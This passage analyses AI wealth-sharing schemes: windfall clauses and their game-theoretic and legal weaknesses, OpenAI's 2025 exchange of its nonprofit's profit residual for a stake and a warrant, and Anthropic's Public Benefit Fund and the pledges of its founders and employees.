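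More danger makes joining more attractive. With five companies instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 45%, the average payoff falls to 0.33, and companies should sign whenever d is below about 0.67. This threshold is higher than their enmity of 0.5, so they would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than the recipients got it. Greater enmity has a similar effect, and so does a smaller range of capabilities, which puts the companies closer together.

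Bova and colleagues also find that companies seldom want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead. The leader might want a smaller pledge, but would still prefer the existing clause to none. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe anyway. That company gains nothing from the clause and is the most likely to win.

These results depend on large pledges. Under the schedule in the 2020 report, a company earning 2% of gross world product gives away about 10% of its profit. In the example with a 60% chance of disaster, a pledge of that size would raise the safety level only from 0.40 to 0.44. A schedule that companies might accept would therefore do little for safety, at least in this model. The model also leaves out what happens after the race. Once a company has won and its AI has proved safe, it has already received all the benefits of the clause and would only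 lose money by paying.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when companies release artificial general intelligence. If the first company to release takes the whole market, each has a reason to release before its rival, even when the danger is still too high. If rivals share the gains equally, this reason disappears, and companies can wait until the expected benefits justify the risk. The paper presents the windfall clause as a way to share the gains, assuming that the clause guarantees the second company a payment. But in the 2020 proposal the money goes to the public. A losing company would benefit only as far as it cared about the causes the money funded, or owned shares in businesses that gained from them.

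### Moving the profits out of reach

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause would look for ways to avoid paying. It might book the profit in a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of everything it owns. It might pay the profit out as dividends before the donation fell due, but company law allows dividends only from what remains after a company has provided for its debts, including a binding donation.

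A company that signed the clause could also sell its AI to one that had not. According to the report, the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to it too. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion, and shareholders would receive $1 trillion of that after donations. Selling it for $2 trillion would leave them with less than $1 trillion, because part of the price would go to the recipients.

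This reply assumes that the company sells for cash at a full price. John Bridge, then a law student, made the most detailed criticism in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. He describes a large shareholder who privately believes that one business unit will soon trigger the clause. The shareholder gets the company to sell the unit to another company, B, in exchange for shares in B, and to distribute those shares to its own shareholders. Since nobody else expects a windfall, the price is modest and the company owes little or nothing. The same people now own the AI through B, which never signed the clause.

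A company can also keep its profit low by spending its revenue, and AI companies have strong reasons to spend on computing. O'Keefe and colleagues left the treatment of reinvested profits to later work. Payments based on market value would avoid the problem, since managers cannot easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund partly resembles this approach, because the fund's stake may grow with the share price. The drawback of basing payments on market value is that a company might owe cash in a year when it made no profit.

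### Whether a court would enforce it

The report's main legal concern was lawsuits to stop a company from paying, which are different from lawsuits to make it pay. Bridge looks at English law and thinks the problem probably exists in other common-law countries too.

When a company breaks a contract, an English court usually orders it to pay for the other side's loss. If the loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chances, but awards nothing for a loss that is only "remote speculation". Suppose a company breaks the clause by selling its technology a year before the windfall. The recipient would have to persuade a judge, probably without access to the company's internal records, that the company had been about to earn more than 1% of gross world product. Bridge expects many judges to find earnings on that scale outlandish until a company achieves them.

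The court could instead order the company to carry out its promise, but it will refuse if the recipient gave nothing in return, if the court considers money an adequate remedy, or if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A quick sale to such a buyer could therefore permanently prevent the recipient from getting the technology.

The company may then do better by breaking its promise. Suppose it owes $251 billion and expects a 30% chance that a court will make it pay in full. Breaking the promise would cost it about $75 billion on average, plus legal fees. Damage to its reputation would add to that cost, but perhaps not by the remaining $176 billion.

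Bridge suggests several repairs. The contract could have a panel of experts estimate the loss, though the company would push to appoint sceptics. It could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, but he thinks a court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty. The recipient should promise something in return, such as publicity for the donations. The most promising repair may be to pay in a special class of shares, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to enforce a promise to pay money.

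His argument is much weaker for a company that has already earned the windfall and refuses to pay. The profits would then be in its accounts, and he accepts that a judge would have little reason to doubt that they exist. The danger is mostly in the years before the windfall, when a company can foresee it and outsiders cannot. Bridge shelved the project in 2023, and his post does not establish how often breaking the contract would be profitable.

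A company that earned several per cent of gross world product might be strong enough to defeat or corrupt the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients an ownership stake, making the company pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. They concede that these measures cannot fully solve the problem.

### Whether it would make the race worse

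Larks argues that a windfall clause could increase the motive to race, because in practice the chief executive would decide where the money went. Ben West gave an example in a comment that Larks endorsed. An executive who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of its profits as they like. If a clause gives away half the profits, the executive has 5% to spend personally and may direct another 50% to causes of their choice. Someone with strong political views might prefer to have the clause, and be more determined to stop a rival from getting the same control.

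A commenter replied that all three designs in the report send the money to bodies the company does not control. Larks answered that the criticism was about how companies would carry out the clause in practice, and that, as far as Larks knew, no company had set up such a binding trust. The report does allow companies "some influence" over spending, to win their support.

In their joining model, Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner could choose its own causes, it might value the donations as much as profit, while the losers disliked them as much as they disliked the winner's profit. The gap between winning and losing would then be as large as without the clause, and companies would be no more careful. For the clause to make the race worse, as Larks fears, the people in charge would have to value control of the donations more than the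 profits they gave up. That seems plausible for a chief executive who owns little of the company, but less so for its other shareholders.

Larks's main remedy is for all the companies to name the same recipients in advance. Equal cash payments to everyone would leave an executive almost no say in who gets the money. Larks thinks oversight by a company's board would help less because the boards of many technology start-ups are weak.

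A clause could also harm safety if investors moved their money to rivals that had not made the same promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipients in non-voting shares, so that the company could still sell shares with a stronger claim on the windfall to new investors. That would protect fundraising but also let the company reduce what the recipients received. Requiring every competitor to sign would remove the disadvantage, but a single refusal, perhaps from a company in another country, would then stop the whole plan.

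### Who has signed, and later versions

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. On Metaculus, 121 forecasters put the chance that one would do so by 2025 at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025 (AABoyles, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, 2020). In October 2025, the question page also showed a related forecast of a 1% chance that a windfall clause would be active five years after artificial general intelligence arrives.

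Recent proposals also aim to share AI wealth, but mostly without a contract. In July 2026 President Trump hinted that American AI companies might make some public "contribution", but he gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). By October, Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and OpenAI was exploring ways to share its profits (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). Unlike a windfall clause, a pledge of shares does not depend on extreme profits.

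Governments could also turn the brackets into a tax. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which favours developing AI through companies open to investors worldwide, mentions an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. A tax would avoid much of the remedies problem, because a government does not have to prove a contract or persuade companies to sign one. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect national taxes on AI profits to benefit mainly the citizens of the country that collects them.

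## How OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged the residual for a stake and a warrant

OpenAI's profit cap, probably the closest a leading AI company has come to a windfall clause, lasted until 28 October 2025. On that day the nonprofit exchanged the residual for ordinary shares and a warrant. OpenAI calls this a recapitalization, the usual term for a change in the kinds of claim a company's owners hold.

### From the first plan to the final terms

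In September 2024 news broke that Sam Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. As *Not For Private Gain* points out, the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The plan did not mention the profit caps.

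In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was between 9% and 19% of the company. The range is wide because investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and it was already seeking investment at a valuation of $340 billion.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It also said it would remove the profit caps, so the nonprofit's residual still had to be priced. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) reported that the terms OpenAI outlined on 11 September would give the nonprofit at least $100 billion in equity. The final stake was worth about $130 billion, or 26% of a company worth $500 billion. Much of the increase since January came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage had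 also grown.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court over the exchange. After nearly a year of talks, Delaware's issued a "statement of no objection" and California's said that his office would not oppose the plan in court, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The company then had these owners:

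| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Altman reportedly took no shares.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that Microsoft, which ended up with 27% of OpenAI, insisted on owning more than the nonprofit, which received 26%. OpenAI had announced that Microsoft held 32.5% before the latest funding rounds. Mowshowitz takes this figure to exclude the nonprofit's interest, in which case giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's share to 24%. But the 32.5% may already have allowed for the nonprofit's interest, and the shares sold in those rounds could then explain the whole fall to 27%.

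### How the payoff changed

Let V be the total that OpenAI eventually pays to all its owners, and let C be the total of the capped claims held by everyone except the nonprofit. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received V − C once the other holders had reached their caps. Before that point, it would have received about 2% of each payment through a capped claim of its own. Under the new arrangement, it receives 0.26 × V.

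On a graph with V along the bottom, the old payoff is almost flat until V reaches C, and then rises by a dollar for every extra dollar that OpenAI pays out. The new payoff is a straight line from zero that rises by 26 cents per dollar. The lines cross where V − C = 0.26 × V, which gives:

V = C / 0.74, or about 1.35 × C

The nonprofit does better with the shares than it would have with the residual if OpenAI pays out less than this, and worse if it pays out more.

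OpenAI has never published C, the total of the capped claims held by parties other than the nonprofit. The 2023 figures in David Schizer's testimony put all the capped claims at $275 billion and imply that C was about $269 billion. On those figures, the nonprofit would get the same amount from its shares as under the old terms if OpenAI paid out $364 billion. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would get $52 billion from its shares, compared with about $4 billion under the old terms. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion from its shares, compared with $731 billion under the old terms.

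Each extra $100 billion of capped claims raises the crossing point by $135 billion. After ten years of the 20% annual increases, C would have been about $1.67 trillion and the crossing point about $2.25 trillion.

V is what OpenAI will eventually have paid out, which nobody knows. The $500 billion valuation is roughly an average over the possible amounts, and the old claim was worth more if those amounts were further apart. Comparing $364 billion with $500 billion therefore doesn't show that the nonprofit lost about $100 billion. In each row of this table the average payout is $500 billion, leaving aside how long the owners have to wait.

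| What OpenAI might pay out | Old claim if C is $269 billion | Old claim if C is $1.67 trillion | 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion for certain | $231 billion | about $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion or nothing, with equal chances | $366 billion | about $11 billion | $130 billion |
| A 10% chance of $5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $473 billion | about $333 billion | $130 billion |

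The residual was much like a warrant on the entire company with an exercise price of C, and a warrant is worth more when the company's future value is less certain. Two people who agreed that OpenAI was worth $500 billion could therefore disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars about how much the nonprofit's residual had been worth.

### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant that pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This requires average growth of about 16.6% a year from October 2025 to October 2040. Tenfold growth would make the company worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Because OpenAI keeps issuing shares, its total value would have to be higher.

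According to OpenAI, the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price is above a set level when the warrant expires, which suggests a gradual payoff. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $1 each, and a foundation owns 260 of them and has a warrant to buy 100 more at $10 each. If the share price is $11 when the warrant expires, the warrant is worth $100, or about nine shares. If the price is $20, the warrant is worth $1,000, or 50 shares. If the foundation takes that gain in new shares, it owns 310 of 1,050, or 29.5%.

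OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, the exact price, or whether the terms adjust when the company issues new shares. Transformer noted at the time that the number of shares was undisclosed, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the details.

In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of the year and listed separate rights to $26.8 billion of OpenAI shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These rights are almost certainly the warrant, since they are not part of the 26% stake and 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, calls them warrants. The press reports of the filing do not give the number of shares.

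The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives a rough estimate of the number of shares the warrant covers. This estimate assumes that the Foundation must pay ten times the 2025 share price, that interest rates are 4%, and that the share price has a volatility of 60% a year, which is high but plausible for an AI company. A 15-year warrant for one share is then worth about half the 2025 price of a share, so a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover about 10% as many shares as OpenAI had. With a volatility of 40%, it would cover about 24% as many. At extremely high share prices, such a warrant could raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to between 33% and 40%, before dilution, whereas its share of the total would have approached 100% under the old terms.

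Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution, which could bias decisions about releasing models. It describes the condition as tenfold growth within 15 years, but by OpenAI's description only the share price at the end of that period counts. A boom in 2030 would therefore earn the Foundation nothing from the warrant if the price had collapsed by 2040. That weakens the incentive to rush, though the Foundation still gains from long-run growth, as it does through its ordinary shares.

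### What the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz called the exchange potentially the largest theft in human history. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. He reasoned that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit was entitled to nearly all of the money in those futures. According to Transformer, he had argued a week earlier that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

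If the nonprofit lost $250 billion, its old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. The table gives a similar figure, $366 billion, for a company that will pay out either $1 trillion or nothing when C is $269 billion. Mowshowitz's lower figure is reasonable if the caps were near the level in Schizer's testimony and OpenAI's value depended on a chance of enormous success. He thought the caps totaled somewhat more, but still expected most of the profits to go to the nonprofit.

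Mowshowitz's higher estimate of the nonprofit's loss, more than $500 billion, does not fit the company's $500 billion valuation. The nonprofit kept $130 billion, so at that valuation it could have lost at most $370 billion. Mowshowitz first believed that the $500 billion excluded the nonprofit's interest, and later corrected this in his post. A loss that large is possible only if the company was worth much more than its valuation, and he did mention a possible listing at $1 trillion.

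Some estimates of the loss are far larger. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of the value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received almost all of that under the caps, but would get about $8 trillion from an undiluted 26% stake. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", partly because money is worth less to anyone who already has so much.

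OpenAI defends the exchange partly on grounds of timing. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, OpenAI could reinvest its profits until it had built AGI, so the nonprofit might have waited decades for its residual. The nonprofit can sell shares much sooner. If money spent on safety or medical research before AGI does several times as much good as money spent afterwards, a smaller sum now could be worth more than a larger one later, provided the Foundation spends it early.

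OpenAI also argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise capital. If so, keeping the caps would have left the nonprofit with the residual of a company with worse prospects. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that all of OpenAI would be worth less than the Foundation's 26% stake if it could not become a normal company, because investors since Altman's brief removal in 2023 had counted on the conversion. The benefit to the company would have to be large to make up for the nonprofit's smaller share. Suppose OpenAI would have paid out $1 trillion with the caps in place and C was $269 billion. The nonprofit would have received $731 billion, and 26% of the payouts is worth that much only if they reach $2.8 trillion. Removing the caps would have to nearly triple either the payouts or the company's chance of success.

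Later fundraising strengthens the case for removing the caps. If the investors who put in $122 billion in March 2026 had accepted a cap of seven times their money, roughly Microsoft's multiple, their claims would have added $854 billion to C. The nonprofit would then have received almost nothing until OpenAI had paid out more than $1.1 trillion. With ordinary shares, their investment reduced the nonprofit's stake by only a few percentage points.

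Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have needed uncapped shares, but sees no reason to have removed the caps for earlier investors too. OpenAI could, in principle, have sold uncapped shares to newcomers and kept Microsoft's limit at the agreed multiple. Some investors had made their funding conditional on a restructuring, but Mowshowitz doubts that people who bought in at valuations below $200 billion would have asked for their money back when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion.

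OpenAI also says the stake and warrant position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success. At the time of the exchange, Microsoft owned slightly more. The Foundation would overtake Microsoft if the warrant produced new shares equal to just over 1% of the company, or if Microsoft sold some of its holding. Selling shares to pay for grants would reduce the Foundation's stake. Even as the largest shareholder, the Foundation could end up with much less than the residual would have paid.

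How the parties agreed on the price gives little reassurance that it was fair. Independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's directors, who approved the terms unanimously, but nearly all of these directors also became directors of the for-profit company. According to Mowshowitz's account of the agreement with California, the attorney general relied on the board's representations that the exchange was fair. The attorney general's decision not to sue is therefore weak evidence that the price was right.

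Not For Private Gain sensibly proposed testing whether the stake and warrant were together worth about as much as the old claims, using the financial projections OpenAI had given its own investors. It considered this unlikely, and the figures that are public support the critics. With C at $269 billion, the old claim was worth more than the stake and warrant combined in every row of the table. The nonprofit got a good price only if the capped claims were several times larger than that, or if the company could hardly have grown with the caps in place.

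### The stake since October 2025

The $852 billion valuation in March 2026 included the $122 billion of new money, according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026), so the existing shares were worth $730 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, while the value of that stake rose to about $190 billion. Shares issued to employees may have reduced the percentage further. The ownership table that The VC Corner describes cannot be used to confirm the percentage, because it is labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and not an official disclosure.

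At that price, OpenAI's shares were worth up to 46% more than at the recapitalization. To meet the warrant's condition, the share price would then have to grow by an average of about 14% a year over the remaining fourteen and a half years. Because OpenAI had issued new shares, the company would have to be worth at least $5.8 trillion to meet the condition, instead of $5 trillion.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing and said it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI's losses were widening by then.

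OpenAI then looked for private money. In mid-September investors were offering to value it at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). That month it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it cut the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

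If OpenAI completes the round on those terms and the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, the Foundation will own about 21.9%, worth $274 billion. If OpenAI then went public and sold the same fraction of the company as Anthropic did in its listing, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 20%. Neither sale would affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

A listing should also resolve some of the open questions about the exchange, because American companies normally have to name their largest shareholders and describe any large warrants in the public version of their listing papers. The listing would also give the Foundation a market where it could sell shares, which it will need if it is to spend as much as it has promised.

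### What the Foundation has spent

When OpenAI announced the recapitalization, it said the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to two areas. One is health and curing diseases, including open health datasets and funding for scientists. The other is "AI resilience", which covers technical protection against the risks of AI and, in Altman's description, AI's economic effects. OpenAI gave no schedule for spending the money. Mowshowitz thought it could achieve a great deal if the Foundation spent it soon, and much less if the Foundation treated it as an endowment.

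The nonprofit had little experience of giving away money on this scale. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its work into the capped-profit partnership, according to Fortune (2026). It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year as the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It gave about $41 million in grants that year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that nearly all of that went to 208 American nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

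Spending has grown quickly since then. 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The approved grants equal about 4% of the $25 billion commitment and roughly half a per cent of the March value of the Foundation's shares.

American law requires private foundations, such as the Gates Foundation, to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* If the rule applied, the foundation would have to spend about $8 billion a year, based on its assets at the end of 2025.

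## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the founders' and employees' pledges

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns and Anthropic's board controls. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a charity that owns its shares in OpenAI and appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, a month before going public, and put 846,840,960 shares into it. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 and about $95 billion at the closing price on 2 December.

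The fund adds to earlier promises. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, and the company matches shares that its employees pledge. Anthropic says all of this totals roughly 20% of the company.

### What the fund holds

The shares are Class N, which carry no general vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, they generally convert to voting Class A shares when their owner sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated party. An independent charity that received shares from the fund would therefore usually be able to vote them.

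The 846.8 million shares were 5% of Anthropic's fully diluted share count on 30 June 2026, which implies a count of about 16.9 billion. After the listing the count was roughly 18 billion, so the fund's stake has fallen to about 4.7%.

### How the stake can grow

*Five Percent, If* (2026), from Token Runner, an explainer site built with Claude, quotes the filing's rule for how the fund can grow. Each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, the board "may, in its discretion" issue new shares to the fund, up to 2% of the total shares at that moment, counting stock options and the fund's own shares. The milestones start from the offer price, so the first is $124.50 and the second is $186.75.

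The share price must also have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, a period of nearly six months, and its average over the ten days before the new issue must be above the milestone too. Even if the shares had risen past $124.50 on 3 December and stayed above that price, the fund could not have received more shares before about mid-April 2027.

To see how the stake grows, suppose the company has 1,000 shares and the fund owns 50 of them. At the first milestone the board issues 20 more to the fund, which then owns 70 of 1,020, or 6.9%. At the second it issues 2% of 1,020, or 20.4 shares, and the fund owns 90.4 of 1,040.4, or 8.7%. Everyone else still has the same 950 shares, while the total grows by a factor of 1.02 at each step. If nothing else dilutes the fund, its stake after n steps is therefore:

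1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ

Adding 2% each time overstates the fund's stake, because the new shares also dilute the shares it already holds. Token Runner's chart adds the percentages this way, showing 7%, 9% and 11% for the first three steps.

| Steps | Share price needed | Fund's stake | Stake if 2% is simply added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $83 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 1 | $124.50 | 6.9% | 7% |
| 2 | $186.75 | 8.7% | 9% |
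| 3 | $280 | 10.5% | 11% |
| 5 | $630 | 14.0% | 15% |
| 11 | $7,179 | 23.6% | 27% |

If the share price rose tenfold, to $830, it would be high enough for five steps but not for the sixth, at $945, and the fund would own about 14% of Anthropic. If the price rose a hundredfold, it would be high enough for eleven steps, and the fund would own about 24%.

These are upper limits because Anthropic pays its staff partly in new shares and may sell more to investors, which dilutes the fund's stake. Suppose the price rises 50% every two years, the board adds the full 2% each time, and the company issues 3% more shares a year to others. After ten years, the fund would own about 11.8% instead of 14%.

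Anthropic's announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), described the rule more loosely, promising up to 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value "above a set baseline". This could mean 50% of the original value each time, so that a tenfold rise would bring 18 additions and a stake of about a third. The filing instead measures each step from the last milestone. It also uses the share price rather than the company's value, so Anthropic cannot reach a milestone just by selling more shares.

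### What the board has yet to decide

Anthropic's fund could grow after a 50% rise in the share price, but the board does not have to add any shares beyond the first 5%. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant, by contrast, gives it a right to shares if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold.

With 18 billion shares outstanding, the first addition would be 360 million shares worth about $45 billion, and the fifth would be worth about $245 billion. Each addition would dilute the other shareholders by just under 2%, soon after their shares had gained 50%, and the directors of a public benefit corporation could defend that. But with sums this large, they could also decide that the company needed the money for computing.

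Anthropic also has not settled who will run the fund. According to the passages that Token Runner quotes, the board decides who gets the money until it approves a governance structure, and the shares "may be transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". Anthropic said in October that it would publish more about the structure in the coming months. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that, as of late November, Anthropic had still not announced a timetable for payouts.

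The fund's recipients are also undecided. Anthropic mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers harmed by AI's effects on the labour market. It has already committed $200 million to that problem but thinks "bolder approaches may be needed". Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has not said what those approaches would be, or whether the fund would pay affected workers directly.

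The announcement made the 5% contribution subject to stockholder approval, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 26 October. Anthropic reported in a filing the same day that it had already contributed the shares, but did not mention a vote. Shareholders of Anthropic, then a private company, may have approved the plan in the eight days between the announcement and the filing.

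### Whether investors have given anything up yet

Anthropic's shareholders own Anthropic, Anthropic owns the fund, and the fund owns Anthropic shares, so the money has so far circulated among them. Anthropic therefore excludes the fund's shares from the share count in its accounts for as long as its subsidiary holds them, although it treats them as legally outstanding.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 1,000 shares, 50 of them in such a fund. As long as the fund gives nothing away, the outside holders of the other 950 shares effectively own the whole company, and each of their shares is worth about $1.05. If the fund donates its 50 shares to a charity, the outside shares are worth $1 each and the charity's shares are worth $50 in total. Value moves from the outside shareholders to the charity when the fund's shares, or the money from selling them, leave the group.

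But investors may pay for it earlier. A buyer who expects the fund to give its shares away should offer $1 from the start. People who bought Anthropic's stock in November knew about the fund, so the $83 price probably reflected some expected giving. If so, most of the cost of the first 5% fell on people who owned shares before the announcement, including the founders and employees.

The main difference for the public is that shares held by a charity are more secure than shares held by a company's subsidiary. The state attorneys general who negotiated over OpenAI's exchange do not supervise an ordinary company's subsidiary as they do a charity. The 5% spending rule for private foundations does not apply to the fund either. Anthropic's board would control a subsidiary holding tens of billions of dollars of stock, and Anthropic has not yet published any rule that would stop the board from using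 that stock if Anthropic ran short of cash.

### Anthropic's reasons for the form, and the replies

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3), the usual form of American charity, so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. This reason is plausible, because a charity has to spend its money on legally charitable purposes, and large cash payments to everyone in an occupation, whether or not they were poor, might not qualify. Anthropic keeps work that is useful to both the public and the business, such as safety research or discounts for nonprofits, inside the company, so the fund is meant for what it could not justify commercially.

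But the fund could stay flexible about what it pays for even if Anthropic's board gave up control of it. Anthropic could put the shares in an independent LLC or trust with the same broad purposes, or give an outside body a veto over any use that benefits the company. It may still do either when it settles the fund's governance.

Anthropic also compares the growth rule with executive pay. Technology companies often promise their executives more stock as the price rises, and Anthropic says it is "directing that equity to the public benefit" instead. The comparison slightly overstates how secure the fund's shares are. An executive with such an award normally has a contract and can sue for the shares once the conditions are met, but nobody can sue if Anthropic's board decides to skip a milestone.

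The choice of causes has drawn political criticism. Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good and that the Trump White House has attacked. When Anthropic announced the fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Olson reports that Budowich listed this among the "insane beliefs" guiding the company's charity. Amodei's remark was about his personal donations in 2010, so it is weak evidence of how the fund will spend. But it does show why people who do not share the founders' views might want to know who will govern the $95 billion, a role that a company board holds for now.

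Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. According to Token Runner, that promise appears in the announcement but not in the filing. The company spends other money on policy, including $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### The founders' pledge

The founders made their pledge when they started the company. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. 80% of those shares were worth $79 billion at the last private price before the listing and $112 billion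 at the offer price, so the founders' pledge is much larger than the fund.

The pledged money is also the least certain part of the total. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, and their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. A founder who withdrew a pledge would face some embarrassment, and perhaps anger from employees who had joined because of it, but would not breach a contract.

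The founders cannot keep the promise yet because they are under a lockup, an agreement not to sell or give away shares for a time after a listing. It lasts for up to a year from 18 November 2026, although some of their shares may be released after about 180 days. They can give the money away without losing their influence, because a founder can part with 98% of their stake and still help cast the founders' joint votes.

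### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charities get 4,000, worth $332,000 at the offer price.

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic will add about $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share. That is an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so most of the pledged shares belong to people on the more generous terms.

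Unlike the fund, the match already appears as an expense in Anthropic's accounts. It came to $541 million in 2025, about 4% of the company's operating expenses. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, presents the wealth that nonprofits stand to receive as a cost to investors. This is fair, because Anthropic pays the match in stock, which dilutes other shareholders.

Charities will have to wait for most of the money. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants over time. Donors cannot take back what they give to these funds, but the law sets no deadline for passing the money on to charities that do the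 work.

### Does it add up to 20%?

Anthropic announced that "roughly 20% of Anthropic shares will be dedicated to the public good", before any additions to the fund, but gave no breakdown. The table below gives a rough one based on published figures. Percentages are of the 16.9 billion shares that existed in June 2026, and the two rows for employees are based on TechCrunch's estimates.

| Part | Shares | Percentage | Value at $83 | Who can still stop it |
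| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | $70 billion | Anthropic's board |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352 million | 8.0% | $112 billion | Each founder |
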